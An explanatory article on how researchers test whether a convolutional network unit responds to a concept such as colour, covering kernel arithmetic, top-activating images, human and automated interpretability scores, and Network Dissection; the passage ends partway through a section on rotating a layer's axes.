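# Testing whether a convolutional network kernel responds to a visual concept such as colour

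## What it means to say that a kernel responds to a colour

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which slides small grids of learned numbers, called kernels, over the output of the layer before. These networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and people who study them often give a single kernel a short label, such as "red detector" or "curve detector". Such a label combines several claims that need different evidence. Colour is a good test case because an experimenter can change the colour of an image and leave the rest of it alone, which is much harder to do with a concept such as "dog".

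### How a kernel produces an activation

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one for red, one for green and one for blue. Each colour's layer of numbers is called a channel. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a kernel of 5 by 5 pixels. The kernel spans all three channels, so it holds 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. At one position, the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the 75 products, and adds a constant called the bias to get one number. The kernel then moves along by a pixel, and the computer repeats the calculation with the same weights. The kernel fits into the image at 28 by 28 positions, so the output is a 28-by-28 grid of numbers.

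Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting value at each position is the activation there. A unit is the whole output grid of one kernel, treated as a single detector. Many papers call it a neuron, filter or feature map. A layer with six kernels has six units, and their grids become the input channels of the next layer, so each kernel in that layer must be six channels deep.

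A kernel in the fifth layer takes only the output of the fourth layer as input. The response of its unit to an image therefore depends on every kernel in the earlier layers as well as on the kernel's own weights, so in deep layers it is more accurate to say that a unit responds to red than that a kernel does.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its activation. This region grows with depth. If every kernel is K pixels wide and moves one pixel at a time, the field after L layers is 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels wide. With 3-by-3 kernels, that is 5 pixels after two layers and 21 after ten. The field grows faster if kernels move in larger steps. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule, in which each layer adds its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before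 it. They calculate that the field at the final layer is 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50. These networks usually take images a little over 220 pixels wide, so ResNet-50's final field is usually larger than the whole image.

Those figures overstate how much of the image matters in practice. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the unit than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve that fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Still, a deep unit that appears to respond to red receives input from a large area of the image, and may be responding to something else in that area.

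### Colour as numbers

People usually describe a colour by its hue (red, orange, green and so on), its saturation (how far it is from grey) and its luminance (how light it is). The HSV system is a common way to compute similar quantities from pixel values. It places hue on a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°. Its V, for value, is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues drew their test colours from the hue circle with saturation and value at maximum. Value only roughly approximates luminance, since pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1 but yellow looks far lighter.

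Vision scientists often prefer opponent axes: red against green, blue against yellow, and light against dark. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) traces the first two to recordings from the 1960s. De Valois and colleagues found cells in a relay between the monkey's eye and cortex that red light excited and green light inhibited, or the reverse, and others that responded in the same way to blue and yellow. Later recordings showed that these axes follow the responses of the eye's cone cells and do not quite line up with the four hues that people experience as pure, so colour names describe even the brain's responses only loosely. Some researchers have argued that "magenta–cyan" would be a better name than "red–green". *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) refers to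 a failure to find any neurons tuned to the pure hues.

Under the strict definition Harris and colleagues use, a cell is opponent if one stimulus excites it and another stimulus of the same kind pushes it below its baseline. Researchers had already found units in a trained network that are excited by two roughly opposite hues, but that is a different property. Establishing opponency also requires knowing what inhibits the unit, and ReLU removes that information by setting every negative value to zero.

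### A kernel with three weights

The smallest colour kernel covers a single pixel. If its weights are 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue, and its bias is zero, its weighted sum is the red value minus the average of the green and blue values.

| Colour | Red, green, blue | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
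| Magenta | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dark red | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pink | 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Any grey | equal values | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cyan | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |

Pure red gives the highest activation and grey gives zero, while dark red, pink and a dull orange such as (0.8, 0.53, 0.27) all give 0.4. The name "red detector" looks fair on the first two results, but an activation of 0.4 alone isn't enough to tell which of the other three colours was in the image.

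The algebra behind this is short. Any colour is a mixture of grey with the fully saturated colour of its hue, scaled by its value. The kernel gives zero for grey, so only the saturated part counts, and the weighted sum comes to

value × saturation × h,

where h depends on the hue alone. It is 1 at red, 0.75 at orange, 0.5 at yellow and magenta, 0 at the two hues a quarter-turn from red, and −1 at cyan. The activation is a product of three properties, and a drop in any one of them looks just like a drop in another. The kernel also gives a positive activation over half of the hue circle, which is a wide band to call red.

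With a bias of −0.5, the kernel outputs 0.5 for pure red, 0.25 for orange, and zero for yellow and magenta. It now responds to a narrower range of hues, but it also outputs zero for dark red and pink, and most people would count at least dark red as red.

The kernel's name is therefore an interpretation, which depends on the images used to test it. Someone who tried this kernel only on ripe and unripe tomatoes would call it a red detector, and someone who tried it only on evening skies might say that it detects warm colours. A wider kernel's response also depends on how colours are arranged in space. Suppose a kernel two pixels wide has the weights above on its left pixel and the same weights with the signs reversed on its right. It responds strongly to a border with red on the left and cyan on the right, but gives exactly zero for a uniform field of red because the two halves cancel. Monkeys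 and people have similar cells, which respond well to colour patterns and weakly or not at all to a plain coloured field.

### Reading weights as pictures

A first-layer kernel can be inspected without test images. It has one weight per pixel for each of red, green and blue, which is the format of a small colour image, so one can shift and rescale the weights so that zero becomes mid-grey, and print them. The printed image shows the pattern to which the kernel responds most strongly, because among all patches of equal overall strength (equal sum of squares), the patch proportional to the weights produces the largest weighted sum. It does not show what else the kernel responds to. For example, the three-weight kernel prints as a plain reddish square, which does not reveal its response to yellow.

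AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012 to classify photographs from the large labelled collection ImageNet, made such pictures familiar. Its first-layer kernels are 11 pixels wide and look mostly like striped edges and patches of opposing colours. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018) measured the colour-responsive kernels and found that they were linear and broadly tuned to two directions in colour space, much as the three-weight kernel is broadly tuned to one. The early layers largely separated colour from light and dark, and units in higher layers responded less to colour on average.

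How cleanly colour separates depends on the design of the network. Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 models and found that when the second layer was very narrow, nearly all its units became opponent in both colour and space, while units in the next layer became non-opponent. Colour units also appear in networks trained for tasks other than naming objects. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found them in the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, though in a somewhat lower proportion than is usual in object-recognition networks. The paper suggests that learning to read text in images may have displaced some of them, but this is unconfirmed.

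The shortcut fails past the first layer. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that a deeper kernel has many input channels, often hundreds, and that each carries the output of an earlier unit rather than a colour. To interpret a large positive weight on channel 87, one must already know what unit 87 responds to. As a quick check that the weights have some spatial structure, the paper reduces the channels to three and displays them as red, green and blue. These colours stand for groups of earlier units, so a red area in the display does not correspond to red in the image.

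Their better method is to work out what the earlier units respond to and then use that to interpret the weights. For example, a unit in the network InceptionV1 gets its strongest inputs from units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones, and the combined weights show that it responds to an absence of colour at the centre of its receptive field. This interpretation is convincing, but it depends on the labels of the earlier units, and any error in those would carry over. Most studies of deep units start from images instead. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) began by finding the patches from 1.2 million photographs that activated each unit most strongly.

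### Response, coverage and use

"This unit detects red" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim, a response claim, is that the presence of red raises the unit's activation. This is true of the three-weight kernel, because replacing a grey pixel with a red one raises the activation from 0 to 1.

A coverage claim is the stronger claim that red accounts for the unit's activations across their whole range, including the intermediate ones. This is false for the same kernel, because yellow and magenta both produce 0.5. Real units can fail in other ways. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) describes a "red-mushroom neuron" in the fourth convolutional layer of VGG-M. If that label is right, turning a brown mushroom red should raise the activation, but a red car should activate the neuron only weakly, so "red" alone would be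 a bad description. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Coverage also depends on the wording of the description. The phrase "red value minus the average of green and blue, where positive" covers the three-weight kernel perfectly, but the word "red" does not.

The use claim is that the network's output depends on the unit's response to red. Suppose the next layer gives the three-weight kernel's channel a weight of zero everywhere, and the channel has no other route to the output. The formula would still describe every activation of the unit, but removing the unit would not change the network's output.

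Exact zeros like that are rare, but milder versions of the gap are common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. These cases show that information can be present in a system without affecting what the system does, but the information is spread over many cells or units, so they are analogous to the single-unit case rather than direct evidence about it.

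The three claims do not strictly build on one another. A unit might respond to both red and wire mesh, which would make the coverage claim false. The use claim would still be true if the network relied on the unit's response to red to separate tomatoes from limes.

### Why the matter is disputed

Some researchers think units are meaningful parts of a network that can be named and studied more or less individually. They can point to work from the 2010s that found units matching nameable objects and textures, and to later experiments by Bau and colleagues in which altering such units changed the network's behaviour.

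There is also evidence against interpreting units individually. Hu and colleagues cite findings from 2018 onward that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task, and they note that whether units look interpretable depends on the choice of basis. A layer of 256 units outputs 256 numbers at each position, and one could replace these with 256 different weighted sums of them without losing information. In the new set, "red" might be spread thinly over dozens of numbers. On that view, a unit that responds clearly to red is partly an accident of which axes one happened to inspect. ReLU does give the original axes a special standing, because it acts on each unit separately, but one should not expect every concept to line up with them. Neuroscientists have the same debate about brains. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* conjectures that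 large populations of neurons represent colour jointly, which would explain why searches for single neurons tuned to the pure hues found none.

Hu and colleagues would treat the idea that the explanation lies in a single unit as a hypothesis, to test against both larger and smaller candidates. That seems right, and it allows that some individual units may pass. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports five colour units in three networks that meet explicit criteria for being understood. If we accept those criteria, the five units refute the claim that no single unit can be understood. The three networks contain many thousands of units, and it is unknown how many of the others would pass.

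## Collecting a unit's strongest images and measuring how well they agree

Researchers often investigate what a deep unit responds to by running a large collection of images through the network and looking at the ones that activate the unit most. If nearly all of these images show something red, the researchers label the unit "red". The method needs few resources and no prior hypothesis, but every step involves a choice that can change the label.

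### From a photo collection to a set of crops

The researcher first chooses a probe dataset, the set of images on which to record the unit's activations. ImageNet is a common choice because many networks were trained on it. If a concept is missing from the dataset, it can't appear among the unit's top images, even if the unit would respond to it strongly.

The network then processes every image, and the researcher reduces the unit's grid of activations to one number per image. Taking the maximum picks out images in which the concept appears anywhere, even in a small spot, while taking the mean favours images that the concept fills. Suppose a small tomato produces an activation of 10 at one position in a 13 by 13 grid and zero at the other 168, giving a mean of about 0.06. A pink wall that produces 0.5 at every position has a mean of 0.5, so it ranks far below the tomato by maximum but far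 above it by mean.

Taking the maximum also shows where in the image the strongest response occurred, so the researcher can crop the image to the receptive field at that position. In VGG-M, the network that Rafegas and colleagues studied, the crops are 7 pixels wide for the first convolutional layer and 27, 75, 107 and 139 for the next four. Keeping only one crop per image also helps, because neighbouring positions cover nearly the same pixels and one photograph could otherwise fill the list with near-copies.

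Keeping very few crops makes almost any unit look coherent, because two images nearly always have something in common. Suppose a unit responds equally well to two unrelated things, and each top image is equally likely to show either. Two top images will then show the same thing half the time, five will all show the same thing about 6% of the time, and twenty almost never will. A concept that accounts for only 5% of the top images is harder to catch. A set of 20 will miss it completely 36% of the time, and a set of 100 less than 1% of the time.

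The last step is to name what the crops share, but more than one answer usually fits. A hundred crops of ladybirds, for example, share the colour red, black spots, a round outline and probably a green background.

### The neuron feature

Rafegas and colleagues replaced part of this inspection with a calculation. For each unit they took the crops that produced at least 70% of the unit's highest activation, up to a maximum of 100, and averaged them pixel by pixel. They called the resulting picture the neuron feature:

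neuron feature = (1 / N) × (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_N I_N)

Here I₁ to I_N are the cropped images, N is the maximum number of crops (100), and each weight w is the crop's activation divided by the unit's highest activation on any image. The 70% cut-off keeps all weights between 0.7 and 1, so the neuron feature is close to a plain average.

The cap and the cut-off affect different units. Rafegas and colleagues plotted the ranked activations of a sample of units and found that some stay high across hundreds of images, while others fall steeply after the first few. The cap of 100 determines which crops are included for units with flat curves, and the cut-off does so for units with steep ones. The cut-off depends on a single image, so if one unusual photograph produces an activation of 10 and every other image produces less than 7, the average includes only that photograph.

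When the crops line up, their average has a recognisable shape. In VGG-M, the averages show coloured and striped edges in the first layer; textures, blobs and curves in the second; and dog faces, cars and flowers in later layers. When the crops vary a lot, the average is a blur. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that units with blurred averages may belong to a distributed code, in which many units represent a thing together. A blur could also simply come from one kind of object appearing in many poses. Averaging preserves colour better than shape in such cases, since a hundred tomatoes in different positions still average to a reddish smudge.

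#### The colour index

To turn the picture into a number, Rafegas and colleagues plot the colour of each of its pixels as a point in a space with three axes. One axis is intensity, which runs through the greys from black to white, and the other two are opponent colour axes. They then find the first principal component, which is the direction in which the cloud of points spreads out most. Pixels on which the crops agree count for more, because the weight of each pixel is the inverse of its standard deviation across the crops. The colour index is the angle between the principal component and the intensity axis, divided by 90 degrees:

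colour index = (1 / 90°) × arccos( b·v / (|b| |v|) )

where b is the intensity axis and v is the principal component. A picture that varies only from dark to light has an angle of 0° and an index of 0. One that varies only in colour, at constant intensity, has an angle of 90° and an index of 1.

For a case in between, suppose the component is split equally between intensity and one colour axis. Then b = (1, 0, 0) and v = (1, 1, 0), so b·v = 1, the lengths are 1 and √2, and the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The angle is 45° and the index is 0.5. If the colour part is twice as large as the intensity part, the angle rises to 63° and the index to 0.70.

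A middling score does not always mean a weak preference for colour. If the average picture is a pure red spot on black, its pixels run from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) in red, green and blue, along a line about 55° from the line of greys. If the opponent axes keep the proportions of the original colour space, the index is only 0.61, because the step from black to red adds brightness as well as redness.

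In VGG-M, which classifies ImageNet photographs, about 40% of the units in the first convolutional layer were classed as colour selective, 30% in the second, and around 20% in the deeper ones. The index is continuous, so these shares depend on the chosen cut-off, but the discussion of them doesn't include its numerical value. The five layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 units, so the number of colour-selective units rises even though the share falls, from about 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and roughly 100 in each of the others.

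#### Two hues that cancel

Averaging a unit's top crops can hide a strong colour preference. Suppose a unit responds equally to red and to cyan, and its top 100 crops are 50 patches of pure red (1, 0, 0) and 50 of pure cyan (0, 1, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is mid-grey. A unit that ignores colour has top crops of every hue, and these also average to roughly grey. Rafegas and colleagues note that crops of different colours give a grey picture and a low index, which they interpret as low selectivity. This interpretation fits the unit that ignores colour but not the red-and-cyan unit, which may not respond to green or yellow at all. Some units in trained networks do prefer two opposite hues.

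In *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023) describe the underlying assumption that a kernel has the same colour properties as the average of its top patches. They also plot the distribution of hues over all the pixels of a unit's top 100 images, which avoids the problem. They rated each unit's colour selectivity by comparing its responses to colour and greyscale versions of the images. The plot had one narrow peak for units rated as highly selective, and was flat or had several peaks for units with low ratings. A red-and-cyan unit should show two narrow peaks on opposite sides of the hue circle, which is easy to tell from a flat line. The plot takes almost no extra work once one has the crops, so there is little reason to rely on the average alone.

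#### The class index

Rafegas and colleagues define a second index for whether the top images show the same kind of object. ImageNet sorts its photographs into 1,000 classes, and each top crop inherits the class of its photograph. The index is

class index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of crops and M is the smallest number of classes that together cover a chosen fraction of the total activation. If all the crops belong to one class, M is 1 and the index is 1. If every crop belongs to a different class, M equals N and the index is 0. With 100 crops from 40 classes, it is 60/99, or 0.61.

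In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-M, more than half of the units scored above 0.6, and about 20% had top images from fewer than 20 classes. In the third layer, only about 5% of the units were "quite" class selective. The first two layers had hardly any such units, although one in the second layer was selective for digital clocks.

In these experiments the chosen fraction was 100%, so a single stray image from a new class raises M by one. Suppose one unit's crops include 61 ladybirds and one crop from each of 39 other classes, while another unit's crops come evenly from 40 classes, two or three from each. Both units score 0.61, though most people would say that only the first is selective for one class. If the required fraction were 60% and the activations were roughly equal, the ladybirds alone would cover it, and the first unit would score 1. The second would need about 20 classes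 and score about 0.81.

The colour and class indexes are more useful together. If the colour index is high and the class index is low, the top images share a colour across many kinds of object, as one would expect from a unit that responds to red. If both are high, as one would expect from a unit that responds to ladybirds, one can't tell from the top images whether the unit responds to the colour or the object.

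### Asking people whether the images agree

Neither index covers concepts such as "fur" or "wheels". A more general test is whether the top images help people predict what else will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised a task to measure this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant has to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

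The first experiment had ten participants and used units from across InceptionV1. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time (±2 points, two standard errors) when the reference images were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images generated to maximise the activation. Without references, participants scored close to chance, which shows that the strong photographs weren't simply more eye-catching than the weak ones.

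A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the images shown. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strong and nine weak ones. The weak images help rule out features. If they also contain plenty of red, the strong ones probably have some other feature in common. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, units that looked especially interpretable did not score significantly higher than randomly chosen ones, which is some reassurance that published examples are not all unusual units picked for their clarity.

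A high score does not show that anyone could name the concept, because participants only had to decide which photograph looked more like one set than the other. Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised that people got it right. The score also does not show which property people used. For a unit with red mushrooms among its top images, one participant might match colours and another shapes, and both would be correct.

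In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the task to larger models. They tested 767 units from nine networks, with 30 crowd workers for each unit, and collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and from about a million training images to 400 million. With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% for every network. None was easier than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then, even though a larger network might have room to give each feature its own unit. Scores varied much more between units in the same network than between network averages, so a network's average is a poor guide to any particular red unit in it.

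### Replacing the people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed giving the same task to a program that measures how similar two images are.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned this into what they call the Machine Interpretability Score. It relies on DreamSim, a measure of image similarity whose developers tuned it to match human judgements. For each new photograph, the program computes the average similarity to the strong reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. It does this for both photographs and takes the difference:

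D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the photographs with strong and weak activation, E⁺ and E⁻ are the two reference sets, and s is the average similarity. Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.60 to E⁺ and 0.30 to E⁻, and the weak one has 0.35 and 0.40. Then D is (0.60 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.40) = 0.35, which favours the correct answer. An S-shaped function converts D into a probability of choosing correctly, with D = 0 giving 0.5, and the score is the average probability over 20 such tasks. The function's steepness is the only number fitted to human data, using 5% of the units that people had already rated.

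The score tracks the human results closely. Its correlation with them was 0.80 across individual units, where the best possible was about 0.82 because 30 responses per unit leave some noise in the human figures. Across whole networks it was 0.98. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict results for untested units. In both GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is much better evidence than the correlation alone, because the program ranked those units before anyone had seen human ratings for them.

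More than 70 million units in 835 networks were scored without human raters. The network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower.

They also scored a ResNet-50 with random weights, before any training, and it was already above chance. The top images suggested that its units depended strongly on colour. The three-weight kernel makes this less surprising, because nearly any set of weights on red, green and blue will favour some colours over others, so the top images of a random kernel can easily share a colour. If a unit's top images are all red, this may be good evidence that the unit responds to red, but it is weak evidence that training made it a red detector. Running the same measurement on an untrained copy of the network would be a sensible control.

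The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images and then declined. Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which help a little in telling classes apart (blue makes a fish more likely), and later replaces them with features that are more useful but harder for people to recognise. The top images of units whose scores fell during training are consistent with this.

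An overall similarity measure can miss a small feature that the images share. If a unit responds to a small red spot in otherwise very different scenes, the measure may give a low score even though every scene contains the spot. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores two other aspects of agreement, how clear the images' common theme is and whether the set contains several distinct meanings, and compares these scores with human judgements in user studies. Separate scores are useful because a unit that responds to both red flowers and wire mesh has two clear themes, which is a different problem from having none.

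#### A language model as the judge

A more recent option is to use a model that handles both images and text as the judge. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a unit, with maps of where in each image the unit responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all the responses. Its output was a yes or no and a short description. The maps help with the small red spot because they direct the model to the spot rather than the whole scene.

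The units came from vision transformers rather than convolutional networks, and the images came from an image generator. Dravid and colleagues compared units with and without close counterparts in another, independently trained network. At each model size, they judged five separate groups of 100 units of each kind. In larger models, the judge approved a higher share of the units with counterparts and a lower share of those without. If convolutional networks behave the same way, checking whether a red unit recurs in a second network would be an easy way to find promising candidates.

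They also varied the number of images from 2 to 50. The share of units that passed fell as the judge saw more images and began to level off at around 20, as one would expect if some units respond to a mix of features. A claim that some percentage of a network's units respond to a single feature therefore means little without the number of images used. They also instructed the judge to accept a shared texture or pattern even if it was hard to name, so a "yes" falls well short of confirming a specific label such as "red".

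### Only the top of the range

All of these measures use a tiny part of the data. A hundred crops out of 1.2 million images are 0.008% of the collection. Even if the crops agree perfectly, they are evidence only about the unit's strongest responses.

The three-weight kernel shows how misleading this can be. On a large set of photographs, its 100 strongest patches would all be close to pure red. The neuron feature would be red, the hue plot would have one narrow peak, and people would easily pick the right photograph. Yellow and magenta produce half of the maximum, which is below the 70% cut-off, so they would never appear among the crops. A researcher who saw only the top crops would have no evidence that the coverage claim is false.

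The top images also can't show whether a unit responds to red in general. Even if they are all red, other red images may activate the unit only weakly. A unit that responds only to ladybirds, for example, has red in every top image but might barely respond to a fire engine. Checking this requires choosing images because they are red and recording the unit's activation on each.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people understand a unit's responses below its strongest activations. For two networks, they kept the same reference images but drew the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then from the 95th and 85th. At the 99th percentile, accuracy already dropped sharply with photographs as references, and it fell close to guessing with synthetic references. The 99th percentile is still a very strong response, though in a collection of 1.2 million images,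 12,000 would activate the unit more. The size of the drop had little to do with how well people had scored on the unit when the new photographs were its most extreme images.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its peak and another at lower activations, because the reference images would be no guide to the second. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate peak at the top of the activations and found a single smooth distribution instead. This is evidence against such a split but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds to several things at overlapping strengths could also produce a smooth distribution. In that case, though, the task would be unfair only because the unit's top images describe it poorly.

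## Scoring a label against a whole labelled dataset

Testing whether a unit responds to red in general requires a dataset in which every red area is already labelled, whether or not the unit responds there. One can then count the places where the unit is active on red, active where there is no red, and inactive on red.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Its probe dataset, Broden, combines several existing collections into about 63,000 images with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover a whole image. For colour, a program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

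Pixel labels matter more for colour than for most concepts. A colour name occurs on average in 59,250 of Broden's images (about 94%), so labelling a whole image as containing red hardly distinguishes it from the others.

The method then takes each unit through four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. In a layer with a 13-by-13 grid, the dataset gives about 10.7 million activations, and about 53,000 of them are above the threshold.
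3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the label map, filling the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring values, and count every pixel that reaches the threshold as active.
4. Compare the active pixels with the pixels that have a given label, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels that are both active and labelled) / (pixels that are active, labelled or both)

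Both counts are totals over the whole dataset, taken before the division, so one photograph of a red wall can affect the score more than dozens of photographs with a small red spot. The counts exclude images that have no labels of the relevant type, such as images without object labels when the concept is an object.

Each unit gets the label with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This makes 0.04 a reasonable convention for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify using 0.04 to decide whether a particular unit detects red.

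### Precision, recall and the 0.5% threshold

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, 4,000 pixels are red, and 700 are both. Then 1,000 + 4,000 − 700 = 4,300 pixels are active or red, and the IoU is 700/4,300, or 0.16. Precision is the share of active pixels that are red, which is 700/1,000 = 0.70. Recall is the share of red pixels that are active, which is 700/4,000 = 0.175.

Precision helps assess the coverage claim, but only for the unit's strongest activations. Here, red does not explain 30% of them. Recall helps show whether red in general activates the unit strongly, or only some kinds of red do.

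The response claim requires comparing red pixels with the rest. If the 1,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the total, the dataset has 200,000 pixels, of which 196,000 aren't red. The unit is active on 17.5% of the red pixels and 0.15% (300) of the others, so red pixels are over 100 times as likely to be active. This is strong evidence that the unit's response is correlated with red, but red may not be the cause. Most of the red pixels might belong to tomatoes, for example, and the unit might be responding to those. None of these numbers is evidence for or against the use claim.

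Recall is only 0.175, partly because the threshold rules out a high value. The unit can be active on only 1,000 pixels, so it can't include more than a quarter of the 4,000 red ones, and its IoU can't exceed 0.25. The scores would be the same whether the unit responded to the other 3,300 red pixels almost as strongly as to the 700 it is active on, or not at all.

The same limit applies to any common label. If a colour covers a share p of all pixels, and p is more than 0.5%, the highest possible IoU is roughly 0.5% divided by p. For a colour that covers 5% of pixels, the limit is 0.10. For a colour that covers more than 12.5%, the limit is below 0.04, so no unit can qualify as a detector for that colour, however closely the unit's activation follows it.

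### Colour units and their scores

MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and Zhou worked, published scores for every unit in several networks. In the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, 13 of the 96 units pass the cut-off, and six of these have colour labels. Three are red (0.11, 0.09 and 0.04), one is yellow (0.07), one is purple (0.05) and one is blue (0.05). Colour units also appear in deeper layers. In the third layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs, 101 of the 384 units pass. These include red units with scores of 0.08 and 0.05, and a blue one with 0.05.

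These scores are difficult to interpret without knowing how common each colour is. An IoU of 0.11 would mean a precision of about 0.50 if red covered 2% of all pixels, but about 0.89 if it covered 4%. At the cut-off of 0.04, with red on 2% of pixels, precision would be only about 0.19, though still well above the 0.02 expected by chance. A unit could therefore qualify as a red detector even though about four-fifths of its strongest activations were on pixels of other colours.

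For the same reason, scores for different concepts aren't comparable. Bau and colleagues list a train unit in ResNet-152 with an IoU of 0.29, but it isn't necessarily a better detector than the red unit at 0.11, because trains and red cover different shares of the dataset. In the first layer of the ImageNet network, white and black score 0.03 or less, and no unit has green, brown or grey as its best label. These colours probably cover large areas of ordinary photographs, so the limit on IoU may partly explain the low scores and missing labels.

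The label can also mislead. One first-layer unit passes the cut-off as a "sky" detector, with an IoU of 0.06. Its kernel is 11 pixels wide, so it can't distinguish the sky from a plain wall of the same colour. It more likely responds to some colour or smooth pattern that is common in skies, and "sky" was the best match among the 1,197 labels. A unit that responds to a border between red and cyan would also get some other label, because Broden has none for such borders.

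Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, showed raters 15 images for each unit, with the active areas highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those areas. For first-layer colour units, the raters accepted 92% of the human-written descriptions but only 44% of the automatic ones. This may be because a person can describe a colour pattern in a phrase, while the program has to choose from a list. Across all types of unit, acceptance of the automatic labels rose from 37% in the first layer to 71% in the fifth.

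The scoring method doesn't assign colour labels indiscriminately. Bau and colleagues tested a network that had learned to add colour to colourless images, and almost none of its units got a colour label. They suggest that units represent the concepts a task requires, but a simpler explanation in this case is that a network can't respond to colours missing from its input.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also used the scores to test whether a layer's individual units match labels better than weighted sums of those units, which can carry the same information.

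The weighted sums come from a rotation, which preserves the distances between the layer's outputs for different images. For example, if one unit responds to red with activation r and another responds to wheels with activation w, a 45° rotation turns them into the mixtures (r + w)/√2 and (w − r)/√2. A red patch with r = 10 and w = 0 gives 7.1 and −7.1, and a wheel with r = 0 and w = 10 gives 7.1 and 7.1. The first mixture has the same value for both, so "red" is a bad label for it. Still, subtracting the second mixture from the first and dividing by √2 recovers r exactly.

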